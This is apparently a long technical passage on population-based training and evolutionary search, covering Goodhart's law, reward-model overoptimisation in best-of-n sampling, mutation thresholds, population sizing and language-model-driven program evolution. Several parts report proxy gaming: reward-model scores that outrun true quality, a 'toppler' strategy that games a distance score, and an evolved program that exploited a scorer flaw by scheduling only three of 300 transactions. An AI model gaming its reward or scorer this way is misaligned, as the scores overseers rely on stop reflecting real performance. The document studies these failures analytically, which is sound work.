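The discount fails if errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors become rare much more slowly than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a simple form of selection that keeps only candidates scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of the goal and its tail is light enough, the average goal value among the selected candidates rises without limit as the threshold rises, provided the goal has no ceiling. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal a lighter one, that average eventually falls back to its value without selection. This happens because a very high score then almost always comes from one huge error, and mediocre candidates are as likely to have such errors as good ones.

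An invented example shows how stronger selection can start to lower performance on the real goal. Suppose the score equals the goal exactly, except that one member in a thousand gets a spurious bonus of ten standard deviations. On the real goal, the winner of a ten-member tournament averages 1.52 standard deviations above the mean, and the winner of a 100-member tournament averages 2.27. With 1,000 members the average drops to 1.37, because the winner is now usually a bonus holder. Far larger tournaments would contain many bonus holders and pick the best of them, so performance on the goal would recover. It would not recover if the errors had a true heavy tail, because larger tournaments would keep finding larger errors. A population of 32 never holds a tournament of 1,000, but copying can cause the same problem. If the bonus belongs to the member and its copies inherit it, it needs to appear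 only once in the whole run to spread through the population.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also trace the outcome to the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. They call the law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal and strong when it does harm. Evidence on real proxies is thin. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two reward models, which are language models trained to predict how people would rate a text. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one, from random strings of text, was ambiguous. That is mildly reassuring, but the theorem showing that the goal rises also requires the error to be independent of the goal, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice.

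In *extremal* Goodhart, the relation between the proxy and the goal changes. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this happens. A relation learned from ordinary cases may be too simple to hold outside them, or the world may work differently at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speeds it was designed for. A formula fitted to ordinary members can't predict either one, which is why *Embedded Agency* considers extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than the regressional kind.

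The goal can also stop rising because members no longer differ in it. After a takeover, members have much the same strategy, and the remaining differences in score may be mostly error. Selection then accumulates error, and a change that slightly harms the goal but slightly raises the score will spread. If members can only improve their scores by giving something up, such as accuracy for length, the goal falls steadily from that point.

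Manheim and Garrabrant's other two mechanisms need someone or something to act on the system. In *causal* Goodhart, an intervention raises the measure by some means other than advancing the goal, as when a teacher changes the grades instead of teaching. This can happen in PBT whenever a hyperparameter affects the score directly, as it would have if Lee and colleagues had ranked their robot controllers by shaped reward. In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent with its own aims exploits the measure.

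### Best-of-n experiments

*Best-of-n* sampling shows most clearly how performance on the true goal changes as selection on the proxy gets stronger. A language model generates n answers to a prompt, and a reward model selects the one it scores highest. This is a single tournament of size n, with all candidates drawn from a fixed model.

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, could not afford enough human ratings to trace the whole curve, so they replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters (adjustable weights). A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the answers, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of them. The team used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller proxy models with between three million and three billion parameters. They then selected on the proxy score and measured the result by the gold score.

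The gold score rose at first and later fell. It followed the curve

R = d × (α − β × d)

where R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The variable d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far selection has shifted the distribution of answers. For best-of-n the divergence depends only on n and equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. The researchers settled on the curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n up to 60,000, where it predicted the results well. It is a better test than most fitted curves get, though it covers one family of models and one kind of task.

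They read α as reflecting regional Goodhart and β as mostly reflecting the extremal kind. Independent, well-behaved noise could not have caused the fall, because under the identity above the gold score always rises with the proxy. Larger proxies and more training data both gave higher gold scores and less decline, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the language model trains on the proxy's scores. This moved the model much further in KL divergence for the same effect, but the two methods looked similar when plotted against the proxy score. PBT often combines both methods, training members on a score and then selecting on the same score.

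The curve is symmetrical about its peak at d = α / 2β, and stopping early loses little of the gain. If the gold score peaks at n = 1,000, best-of-ten already achieves 74% of the peak gain and best-of-100 achieves 95%. Going on to best-of-60,000 loses only 9% of the peak gain.

Later work has confirmed the rise and fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible shapes: the true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. It calls the best operating point the "hacking threshold". *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that combining several reward models reduces the problem without removing it, and takes more compute. It proposes pessimism with a single reward model, where the selector lowers scores that appear unreliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, warns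 that picking the top-scoring answer can make results worse if the reward model is flawed.

For someone deciding how far to select, the most useful addition is a rule for how the gain depends on the proxy's training data. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for this. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the best achievable gain grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. Under this rule, selecting harder helps only until K reaches log M, because the comparisons then hold no more information to select on.

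They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxy models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each of 128 test prompts had 8,192 candidate answers. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, against 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and no statistical test separated it from the square root of log M for that proxy. The evidence for diminishing returns to data is therefore strong, but the evidence for the exact formula is weaker. Realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, gave the same pattern with a slightly looser fit.

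The rule gives only rough advice on n. The KL divergence of best-of-n is about ln n − 1, so doubling the permitted K roughly squares the number of candidates, and the upper and lower bounds in the theory differ by about a factor of two. Aouad and colleagues could find each peak from the gold scores because their experiment had a gold model. A designer who has only a proxy and can collect only a limited number of real judgements has to estimate where the peak is.

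### Estimating the correlation and setting the pressure

The direct way to check a proxy score is to judge a sample of members by the real goal and compute the correlation between those judgements and the members' scores. The judgements might come from a panel of people or a long test on real hardware, either of which would be too slow to use on every member at every round. The judges should not see the scores.

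Small samples give imprecise estimates of the correlation. If the correlation across all 32 members of a population is 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 0.72. With 100 members it runs from 0.34 to 0.63, so it helps to collect judged members over several rounds, as long as the strategies have not changed much in between.

The sample should also cover the whole range of scores. If score and goal are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5 across the population, the correlation within the top fifth is only 0.26, because those members differ less in score. A designer who judged only the leaders would underrate the proxy. The correlation within the top fifth is also a rough check for extremal Goodhart, since a clearly negative value suggests that the relation between score and goal is breaking down. When few members have been judged, comparing the average goal value in the top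 band of scores with that in the band below gives much the same information and is easier to interpret.

Scoring every member twice shows how much of the error is noise. The correlation between the two sets of scores equals the square of the correlation between a single score and the member's long-run average. If the two sets correlate at 0.49, a single score correlates at 0.7 with the average, and averaging more scores can bring that correlation close to 1. Any error left in the long-run average, relative to the real goal, is bias.

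You can also use the judged sample to see directly how hard to select. You draw many random groups of two, three, five or ten members, pick the member with the best proxy score in each group, and average the winners' real values for each group size. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues used a more efficient version to get the whole curve of average real value against group size from one pool of answers. The method doesn't assume a bell curve and needs no further judgements, but it can't account for anything missing from the sample, including strategies that emerge later in training.

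If the curve is still rising at ten, whether the extra selection pressure is worthwhile depends on the correlation ρ. Moving from tournaments of two to tournaments of ten adds 0.98 × ρ standard deviations to the goal in each round, while the extra loss of diversity is the same whatever ρ is. At a correlation of 0.9 the extra gain is 0.88, and hard selection may be worthwhile on problems where early choices do not close off later ones. At 0.5 the gain is 0.49, and two-member tournaments or the 2017 rule are safer. Any spare computation should then go into re-scoring if noise is a large part of the error. At 0.2 the gain is 0.20, and improving the score will almost certainly help more than selecting harder on it. These cut-offs are a judgement based on the arithmetic, and no PBT experiment has tested them.

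An estimate of the correlation made early in the run will not stay valid, because the correlation changes as the population does. Measuring it again can help, and so can replacing the proxy. Assuming that the constants stay the same each time, Gao and colleagues calculated that training a new reward model on fresh feedback at k points during reinforcement learning would add β × d × ln k to the final gold score. The gain comes only from the β term, so the loss to ordinary noise remains.

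The thirty-two walkers show why the sample must be judged against the right goal. Across that population, a machine's measured distance has a correlation of 0.73 with its current average distance, which would reassure a designer who judged the sample by longer testing of the same kind. But the correlation between measured distance and the distance each machine would cover after full training is −0.68. Averaging over more trials raises the first correlation towards 1 and pushes the second to −0.93, because only noise gave the walkers a chance against the hoppers. When the correlation is negative, any increase in selection pressure makes the outcome worse. To discover the problem, the designer would have to train a few machines of each type fully and compare the results.

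## Choosing how much to mutate

Selection can only copy existing members, so anything new has to come from mutation. But mutation also damages copies of good members, and if it damages them faster than selection makes them, the population loses its best solution. A short calculation gives the mutation rate at which this happens.

### The mutation threshold

Suppose that in every round mutated copies replace the whole population, and no member survives untouched. With tournaments of size k, the best member gets about k copies per round while it is rare. Let χ (the Greek letter chi) be the expected number of changes per copy. If a solution is a string of n digits and each digit changes independently with probability χ/n, a copy escapes all change with probability (1 − χ/n)^n, which is close to e^(−χ) for long strings. The expected number of perfect copies is therefore

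k × e^(−χ)

The best solution spreads if it leaves more than one unmutated copy per generation on average, and dies out if it leaves fewer. For tournaments of size k, the threshold is χ = ln k expected changes per copy, which is 0.69 for tournaments of two, 1.10 for three, 1.61 for five and 2.30 for ten. A common default of one expected change per copy is therefore too high for tournaments of two.

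The term *error threshold* for such a limit comes from Manfred Eigen's model of molecular evolution. *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011) applies the term to small evolved programs under tournaments of two and defines it as the mutation probability at which the best-performing class goes extinct. *The quasispecies regime for the simple genetic algorithm with ranking selection* (2014) measures selection by the tournament size, which it calls "selection drift".

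Even below the threshold, only some members of the population are perfect copies of the best solution. If x is their share, a tournament of k members picks one with probability 1 − (1 − x)^k, and the copy stays perfect with probability e^(−χ), so x settles where x = e^(−χ) × (1 − (1 − x)^k). For tournaments of two, this simplifies to x = 2 − e^χ. The table assumes a large population and no mutations that recreate the best solution.

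| Expected changes per copy | Tournaments of 2 | Tournaments of 3 | Tournaments of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 55% | 60% |
| 0.7 | extinct | 38% | 48% |
| 1.0 | extinct | 10% | 31% |
| 1.5 | extinct | extinct | 5% |

Most members outside these shares are damaged descendants of the best member, so they make the population look varied but add few real alternatives.

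A small population needs a mutation rate some margin below the threshold. In a population of 32 with tournaments of two and an average of half a change per copy, the best member leaves 1.2 perfect copies on average but has a 30% chance of leaving none.

### The theorems behind it

Lehre (2011), in *Fitness-Levels for Non-Elitist Populations*, proved that the threshold separates fast searches from hopeless ones. His assumptions match the calculation above: each round replaces the whole population, each copy has one parent drawn independently of the others, and every digit flips independently with probability χ/n. He first showed that the expected number of copies of any member is at most k, because each round holds N tournaments and a given member takes part in each with probability at most k/N.

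If k exceeds e^χ by a constant factor and the population is at least a certain multiple of ln n, the expected time to solve OneMax grows polynomially with the length of the string. If k is below e^χ by a constant factor, an earlier theorem of Lehre's shows that the time almost certainly grows exponentially. That theorem applies to any problem with few optimal solutions, as long as the population is not exponentially large.

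The same threshold applies to other selection rules if k is replaced by the largest expected number of copies of any member. Linear ranking gives the best member at most two copies, so it allows at most 0.69 changes per copy and can never support one. Truncation also allows 0.69 changes when it fills the next population from the top half, and 1.61 when it uses the top fifth.

Knowing that running time grows exponentially doesn't tell us much about a problem of a given size, so Doerr (2020) derived explicit bounds in *Lower Bounds for Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms via Negative Multiplicative Drift*. An algorithm that keeps the better half of its offspring as parents needs more than 13 million scorings on average to solve OneMax with 500 digits. Doerr also simplified Lehre's proof and showed that the time grows faster than any polynomial even if the number of copies is only slightly below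 the threshold, as long as the shortfall shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, where n is the length of the string. He also proved that fitness-proportionate selection without crossover takes exponential time on OneMax whatever the population size.

A run above the threshold can still do well at first. Lehre and Yao (2010), in *On the Impact of Mutation-Selection Balance on the Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms*, studied linear ranking on a problem where the score is the number of ones before the first zero. A member whose leading ones fill a share ξ of the string passes them on intact with probability e^(−χξ), where χ is the average number of changes per copy. If the best member gets two copies, progress stops where 2 × e^(−χξ) = 1, or ξ = 0.69/χ. With an average of one change per copy, the population stops improving when the leading ones fill about 69% of the string.

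This stall resembles premature convergence because the best score stops rising in both cases. But when mutation is the cause, the members of the population should still differ noticeably from one another. The population then needs less variation, not more as it would if it had converged. Lowering the mutation rate as the solutions improve avoids the problem, since a better solution has more parts that mutation can damage.

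Lehre and Yao also constructed a problem on which both too much and too little mutation fail. They took the leading-ones score and hid the optimum among strings close to those with a chosen share of leading ones. If that share is one half and the best member gets 1.5 copies, the search is fast at χ = 0.81. It takes exponential time at any constant χ above 0.81. Below about 0.45 it takes exponential time on average, because the population climbs past the hidden optimum. Their theorem does not cover the range between. The best balance depends on where the optimum lies, so no single ratio of selection to mutation suits every problem. This problem is artificial, so its narrow band of good settings may not be typical.

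### Which changes count

In most real solutions, many mutations do no harm, so counting them all overstates the danger. Lehre's general condition replaces e^(−χ) with the probability that a mutated copy is at least as good as its parent. The tournament size must exceed one divided by that probability.

A designer can estimate this number by mutating the best member a few dozen times, scoring the copies and counting those that do no worse. Suppose a language model rewrites programs and one rewrite in five scores at least as well as the original. Tournaments of five are then at the limit, so the designer should use larger tournaments or protect the best program. Noisy scores make the count less reliable, so the designer should score the parent and each copy several times.

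Mutation breaks some strategies more easily than others. In the example of the thirty-two walkers, suppose mutation also changes the controllers' weights, and each weight a strategy relies on has a 2% chance of a harmful change per copy. If walking relies on 50 weights and toppling on five, a copied walk survives intact 36% of the time (0.98^50) and a copied topple 90% of the time (0.98^5).

With tournaments of two, the best walker leaves an average of 0.73 intact copies per round even when it has the highest score in the population, so walking disappears. A toppler in the same position leaves 1.8. Too much mutation therefore favours simple strategies, and gamed solutions are often simple. Tournaments of three would barely preserve walking, at 1.09 copies. Halving the mutation rate while keeping tournaments of two works better, at 1.21 copies.

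### Protecting the best member

An algorithm is *elitist* if it carries at least one of its best members into the next round unchanged. The threshold does not apply to elitist algorithms, because mutation cannot destroy the unchanged copy.

Foxabbott's *Diversity Is All You Need (To Converge)* summarises two results on elitism. Günter Rudolph proved in 1994 that a standard genetic algorithm without elitism keeps finding the optimum and losing it again, while one with elitism eventually finds it and keeps it. Carsten Witt proved in 2013 that the simplest elitist search, which keeps one solution and tries one mutant at a time, needs an expected (e^c / c) × n ln n scorings, approximately, to solve OneMax, where c is the expected number of changes per mutant. This is lowest at c = 1, where 500 digits take roughly 8,400 scorings, compared with Doerr's 13 million for the non-elitist algorithm.

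Under elitism, too much mutation slows the search but doesn't make it hopeless. Making three changes per mutant on average takes about 2.5 times as long as making one, and making ten takes about 800 times as long. Lowering the average from one to a half adds only about a fifth to the search time, so under elitism it is safer to set the rate too low than too high.

Elitist algorithms still need to balance selection and mutation on problems with many local optima. Foxabbott ran an elitist algorithm with 30 members on the Rastrigin function, a bowl whose surface is covered in dents one unit apart. Mutation added a random step to each coordinate. With tournaments of ten and steps averaging 0.15, the population settled in the wrong dent because steps long enough to reach the next one were very rare. With tournaments of two and steps of 3.5, the population wandered. With tournaments of five and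 steps that shrank from 1.2 to 0.24 over the run, it reached the bottom of the bowl. A sweep over both settings found a narrow diagonal of good combinations, in which larger tournaments went with larger steps. These demonstrations used one two-dimensional function, but they agree with the theory.

The 2017 truncation rule is close to elitist, since a top member stays in place and gains about one copy per round. The number of intact versions of the best member grows by a factor of 1 + e^(−χ) per round, which is always above 1. At χ = 2 harmful changes per copy, the factor is 1.14, compared with 2 when there are no harmful changes, so the number of intact versions takes five or six rounds to double. Such strong mutation also wastes most of the training spent on new copies.

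Elitism protects the best member only partly, because ordinary training continues to change that member and can ruin it. Keeping saved weights from earlier in the run solves this problem. When the score is a proxy, elitism also protects a member that scored well by luck or by gaming the proxy as reliably as it protects a good one.

### How far a setting can move

Because the 2017 loop mutates only hyperparameters, a new copy initially performs exactly as well as its parent, and a bad learning rate does damage only through later training. The designer has to judge how quickly mutation can move a setting to a good value.

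Suppose the ideal learning rate is a tenth of the current one, and each mutation multiplies it by 0.8 or 1.25. Ten decays in a row leave 0.8^10, or 11%, of the original rate. If selection does not care about the learning rate, ups and downs arrive at random and mostly cancel. The typical distance travelled, in steps, is then the square root of the number of changes, so a tenfold move takes about 10.3², or 106, changes. The same calculation for other factors gives:

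| Factor up or down | Changes for a tenfold move, all one way | Changes for a typical tenfold move at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 24 | 584 |
| 1.25 | 10 | 106 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 32 |
| 2 | 3 | 11 |

Small factors also have the disadvantage that a 10% change in the learning rate may alter the score by less than the noise. Selection then does not reliably favor good changes over bad ones, and the setting drifts at random. Large factors produce visible differences but keep the setting from settling close to its ideal value. Changing several settings at once also makes selection less effective, because with three settings only one copy in eight has all of them moved in the right direction. It is sensible to start with factors of 1.5 or 2 when the initial settings are guesses, and to reduce them once the scores stop responding.

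The usual mutation factors of 0.8 and 1.2 also push values down over time, because applying one of each leaves 0.96 of the original value. After 100 random changes, the median setting is 0.96^50, or 13%, of where it started, without any selection. A falling learning rate may therefore look like a schedule that the population discovered when part of the fall comes from the mutation factors. Factors of 0.8 and 1.25 avoid this because they cancel exactly. Even then, a fall may reflect selection on short-term gains, since lowering the learning rate often improves the score quickly.

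In genetic algorithms, self-adaptation is a close counterpart to copying hyperparameters. Each member carries its own mutation rate and passes it on. Dang and Lehre (2016) note in *Self-adaptation of Mutation Rates in Non-elitist Populations* that experiments support self-adaptation for problems with continuous variables but are less conclusive for discrete ones.

### Does mutation help? Population-Based Post-Training

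Xu and colleagues ran the clearest recent test of mutation in PBT. In their main experiment, they trained eight copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about four billion weights, on Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles that a program can mark automatically. Each copy trained for 66 hours on four GPUs. They compared this population with eight independent runs that had the same computing budget.

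Their selection rule is stricter than the 2017 one, because they found that replacing a language model's weights too often reduces diversity. With eight members, only the two lowest-scoring can change, and how far a member lags behind the best one decides what happens to it:

- If the lag exceeds both one standard deviation of the population's scores and 5% of the best score, the member takes over the weights of a stronger one. Each of its settings comes from itself or the donor with equal probability, and then mutates.
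- If the lag is smaller but exceeds both a tenth of a standard deviation and 2% of the best score, the member keeps its weights and only its settings mutate.
- Otherwise it carries on unchanged.

So a lagging member often gets new settings while keeping its own lineage. The donor can also be a checkpoint saved earlier in the run, if it matches or beats the current best. This adds elitism, which plain PBT lacks.

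The margins filter out less noise than they appear to. If the best member solves 80% of the validation puzzles and the standard deviation is three points, a member mutates its settings when it trails the best by 1.6 points and copies another member's weights when it trails by four. Each validation score rests on two attempts at 229 puzzles, so its standard error is about 1.9 points if the attempts are independent. The mutation margin therefore gives little protection against an unlucky score, and the copying margin gives substantially more. This difference is probably appropriate, since mutating a setting is much easier to undo than discarding a member's weights.

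To separate the effects of selection and mutation, Xu and colleagues ran a version without mutation. They tested it starting from hand-tuned settings and from plausible but poor ones, which had a higher learning rate and smaller batches, among other changes. The figures are test accuracies averaged over the last fifth of training, and the best member is the one with the highest validation score.

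| | Independent runs | Selection only | Selection and mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor settings, average of eight | 40.87% | 70.07% | 76.40% |
| Poor settings, best member | 45.86% | 70.47% | 76.74% |
| Tuned settings, average of eight | 75.40% | 77.73% | 77.59% |
| Tuned settings, best member | 78.00% | 77.76% | 78.12% |

From the poor settings, selection alone recovered 29 points, as learners that had deteriorated restarted from better weights. Mutation added another six points and brought the population close to the tuned runs. From the tuned settings, mutation added nothing, and the best independent run did as well as the best member of either population. Mutation therefore seems most useful when the starting settings may be poor.

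The comparison between the two starting points is partly confounded because the runs that began from poor settings also used stronger mutation. In those runs, each setting changed with probability 0.3, by a factor between 1.1 and 2.5. In the tuned runs, each changed with probability 0.2, by a factor between 1.1 and 1.5. By the random-walk calculation, a setting would typically need about 48 mutations to move tenfold under the stronger mutation and about 355 under the weaker. Weak mutation of good settings could do little to help or harm. Each condition also had only one population, and its eight members copy from one another, so their close agreement should not be counted as eight independent results.

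The final settings show both steering and drift. In the runs that started from poor settings, the median learning rate fell from 0.0001 to 0.000027, below the hand-tuned 0.00005. The number of attempts per puzzle rose from 4 to 10, close to the tuned value of 8. Random changes could typically lower the learning rate that much within about 15 mutations, so the gain in accuracy is stronger evidence of steering than the lower learning rate.

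Meanwhile the upper limit on the size of each policy update doubled, moving away from its tuned value. By then six of the eight members were using a training method that ignores this limit, so it could drift. Anyone who copies the final settings of a PBT run into a new project should check which of them had any effect.

One mutable setting was the evaluation temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Changing it can raise the score without improving the learner. In these runs it fell from 0.1 to about 0.06, which is too small a change to explain a gain of six points, but a designer who wants to compare learners should keep such settings fixed.

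In a separate experiment on a mixed set of mathematics, coding and other tasks, the team combined a population's final settings into one fixed configuration and trained eight new models with it. These models beat the original independent runs but not the PBT population, so some of PBT's benefit came from copying weights or changing settings during training.

### When a language model makes the changes

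When a language model rewrites the programs, no number corresponds directly to χ. Genetic-algorithm theory assumes that mutation keeps producing new variants. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, tested that assumption by removing selection. They asked a model to mutate a short program, then to mutate the result, and repeated this 300 times, accepting every valid program.

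The programs were written in a small language of conditions, loops and actions, and they steered an agent around a grid. For each program, the researchers also recorded a skeleton, which is the program's structure with details such as directions and actions blanked out. Replacing "turn left" with "turn right" gives a new program with the same skeleton.

One experiment ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons in 300 steps, and the median was about ten. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs. A classical mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with randomly generated code, visited about 143 skeletons from the same starting programs, so the small programming language does not explain the model's low diversity.

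Requests that seemed similar in meaning could lead to very different numbers of skeletons. With 30 chains for each of four wordings, "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to 140 skeletons on average, about as many as random mutation, while "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to 1.7. The researchers therefore advise testing a request in a chain without selection before using it.

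Variety also depended on the model. Among the seven tested, Claude Sonnet 4 stayed within a single skeleton in at least one chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached as many as 225. Models tested with and without reasoning consistently produced more variety with it. Each pairing of model and wording had only one chain, and most of these models are small or old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems.

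Gurkan and colleagues measured the structure of programs, not their behaviour, so programs with the same skeleton may still do different things. Their language is also far simpler than Python, which models handle much better. They leave open whether selection could push a model beyond the structures it usually produces. Even so, the result weakens the case for selecting hard in program evolution and relying on mutation to restore lost structures, because a model that keeps returning to a few structures may never produce the others again.

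## Choosing the population size

Doubling a PBT population doubles the compute, because every member trains for the whole run. Extra members slow the loss of diversity due to chance, but they do little to slow the spread of a member that clearly leads on the proxy score.

### Drift when all scores are equal

Genetic drift removes variety even if no member is better than another. If all scores are equal and each place in the next population goes to a copy of a random member, families die out until only one is left.

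Tracing ancestry backwards gives the time it takes. Two members share a parent with probability 1/N, so their lines of descent meet N rounds back on average. When k lines remain, they form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and the next meeting is about 2N/(k(k − 1)) rounds away. Adding these waits from N lines down to two gives a total of

2(N − 1) rounds.

The last two lines take N rounds to meet, so for about half of this time only two families are left.

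Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, measured the time directly by giving random strings of 100 digits the same score, allowing copying but no mutation or crossover, and counting rounds until all the strings were identical. Over 100 runs at each size, the average was 205 rounds for 100 members, 394 for 200 and 818 for 400. The formula gives 198, 398 and 798.

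The time grew in proportion to the population size for almost every selection rule tested. The main exception was exponential ranking, which loses more diversity in larger populations.

Shuffled pairing, which gives every member exactly two tournaments, also slowed drift. With 100 members, it increased the time to 396 rounds, about as much as doubling the population would, without extra training. The benefit shrinks as tournaments grow. The time was 298 rounds for tournaments of three and 228 for ten.

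### Drift and takeover compared

The population drifts more slowly under the 2017 truncation rule than under random copying because most members stay in place. If the scores are pure noise, redrawn at each selection, two members share a parent with probability just under 0.6/N. The table compares the resulting drift time with the takeover time of a clear leader under the same rule.

| Members | Selections until one family is left, scores pure noise | Selections until a clear leader takes over |
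|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 5 |
| 20 | 66 | 6 |
| 40 | 132 | 7 |
| 80 | 266 | 8 |

Each doubling of the population doubles the drift time but adds only one selection to the takeover time. Adding members therefore does little to protect slow strategies from a strong early leader. If the example of the thirty-two walkers had a population of 64 with the same mix, there would be 2 topplers, 20 hoppers and 42 walkers. When the bottom quarter copies the top quarter, the walkers still disappear at the third selection, because the rule replaces a fixed share of the population.

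The drift times also affect how to interpret the 2017 family trees. The Atari agents trained for 250 million steps, with one to ten million steps between selections, so each member had 25 to 250 chances to copy another. In a population of ten, drift alone could leave only one founder's descendants in that time. That outcome is therefore weak evidence of strong selection in a small population, and somewhat better evidence in a population of 80.

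A larger population starts with more strategies. If each initial member has a 1 in 20 chance of developing a strategy worth keeping, the chance that at least one does is 40% in a population of 10, 87% in a population of 40, and 98% in a population of 80.

A larger population also makes the outcome depend less on luck. Suppose half the members follow a strategy that scores 0.2 standard deviations better on average than the other half's, scores get fresh noise every round, and selection uses tournaments of two. The better strategy's share p then grows by about 0.11 × p(1 − p) per round. Under a standard approximation from population genetics, its chance of eventually filling a population of N members is 1/(1 + e^(−0.11N)). This is 75% with ten members, 90% with 20 and 99% with 40.

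### Enough members to see through the noise

In the classic theory, a population must be large enough for selection to tell good parts of a solution from bad ones. Selection uses only the score of a whole member, so a member's poor parts can hide the contribution of a good one. Goldberg, Deb and Clark call this *collateral noise* in *Genetic Algorithms, Noise, and the Sizing of Populations*, and consider it the major source of variance in many problems.

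A simple case shows how the argument leads to a number. Suppose a part comes in κ equally common versions, so that N/κ members carry each one. Let d be the difference in average score between the best version and its closest rival, and σ the standard deviation of the scores among members with the same version. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard error of σ√(2κ/N). To keep the chance of ranking the two versions wrongly at α, d must be z times this error, where z is the point that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability α. Solving for N gives

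N = 2z²κ(σ/d)²

With two versions and a 10% chance of error, z is 1.28. The population needs seven members if the versions differ by a full standard deviation, 27 if they differ by half of one, and 106 if they differ by a quarter. Scoring each member more often reduces the part of σ that comes from measurement but not the collateral noise, because the other parts of the member really affect its score.

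Goldberg and colleagues tested their sizing equation on five functions and found its predictions conservative, provided the calculation included every major source of noise. They interpreted the predicted size as a rough boundary between two kinds of behaviour. In smaller populations, the algorithm makes many wrong choices, and the result depends on chance or on later mutations correcting them. In larger populations, the algorithm reliably selects the good parts, and crossover quickly combines them.

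Only some of this carries over to PBT. The 2017 loop has no crossover, so a large population can contain a good learning rate in one member and good weights in another without ever combining them. The formula also assumes a single decision, while PBT selects many times. For versions 0.2 standard deviations apart, the formula gives about 164 members at a 10% chance of error, while the takeover calculation above gives only 20. The takeover calculation assumes that all the noise is drawn anew in every round, so small advantages add up. In a real run, some of the noise comes from inherited weights and persists in a family, so the number needed is probably between 20 and 164.

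### The experiment of 2017

Jaderberg and colleagues tested populations of 10, 20, 40 and 80 members on four Atari games, using the truncation rule. They repeated each condition three times and compared the best final member with the best of an equal number of learners that never copied one another. The table shows PBT's lead, calculated from their average scores.

| Game | 10 members | 20 members | 40 members | 80 members |
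|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | −13% | +49% | +41% | +47% |
| Gravitar | +4% | +8% | +12% | +26% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | −2% | +8% | +32% | +38% |
| Enduro | +7% | +18% | +7% | +6% |

With ten members, PBT lost on two games and gained little on the other two, but with 20 or more it won on all four. Jaderberg and colleagues concluded that 20 to 40 members are enough for strong, consistent improvements, and that larger populations tend to do better, with diminishing returns.

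The evidence for a threshold between 10 and 20 members is suggestive, but it rests on three repeats per condition. The clearest evidence that small populations give erratic results is on Amidar, where the ten-member score was 1,511 with a reported margin of 400. On Gravitar, the margin was about 5% of the score at both 10 and 80 members. Gravitar's largest gain came from the last doubling of population size, so returns did not diminish evenly.

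In the same results, PBT with 40 members beat 80 independent learners on all four games, for example by 8,124 to 6,506 on Ms. Pac-Man. With 20 members, it beat the 80 independent learners on Amidar and Enduro but lost on the other two games. In these experiments, sharing therefore helped at least as much as doubling the computing budget once the population reached 40.

### One large population or several small ones

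A designer with enough compute for 80 members could run eight separate populations of ten instead of one population of 80, and keep the best result. The 2017 experiments do not include this comparison. If a small population finds a good strategy with probability p, at least one of m such populations finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. With p = 0.3, four populations of ten succeed 76% of the time, so a single population of 40 is preferable only if it succeeds more often than that.

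Separate runs also limit the damage from a bad strategy that spreads quickly. If one starting member in 32 topples on average, a single population of 80 has a 92% chance of including a toppler, whose copies can then fill the whole population. If the 80 members are split into eight populations of ten, about six of those would start without one. But separate runs help only if the designer can recognise the best result at the end. A designer who compared the final results on the same flawed score would still pick the topplers.

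Program evolution provides more data on this choice, because one search needs far less compute than one PBT run. In *Evolution or Illusion*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) call the number of independent searches *width* and the number of steps in each search *depth*. They ran 40 searches of 200 steps for each combination of three systems (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) and five tasks, using the same language model throughout. Three tasks were computer systems problems (scheduling requests to a language model, planning data transfers and ordering database transactions), and two were geometry problems. From the logs, they calculated the expected best score for every width up to 40 and every depth up to 200.

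The best split between the number of searches and their length varied. With 800 programs, a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best on the request scheduler with four searches of 196 steps, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 searches of 22 steps. Across the three systems tasks, six of the nine method-task combinations did best with four to seven searches of more than 100 steps each.

Running too few searches can also make comparisons between systems misleading. On the data-transfer task, EvoX had the lowest expected score of the three systems when each ran one search and the highest when each ran 40. Oved and colleagues note that published comparisons usually rest on a single search, and at most about three.

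The study's optimum depths are a limited guide for other work, for two reasons. At the full budget, the best splits on the systems tasks used between 32 and 40 searches, and 40 was the largest number in the grid, so the grid may be too narrow to show where adding searches stops helping. AdaEvolve's best depth on the transaction task was only 40 steps, but its top program exploited a flaw in the scorer by scheduling only three of the 300 transactions, so the early peak probably reflects how soon the search found the flaw.

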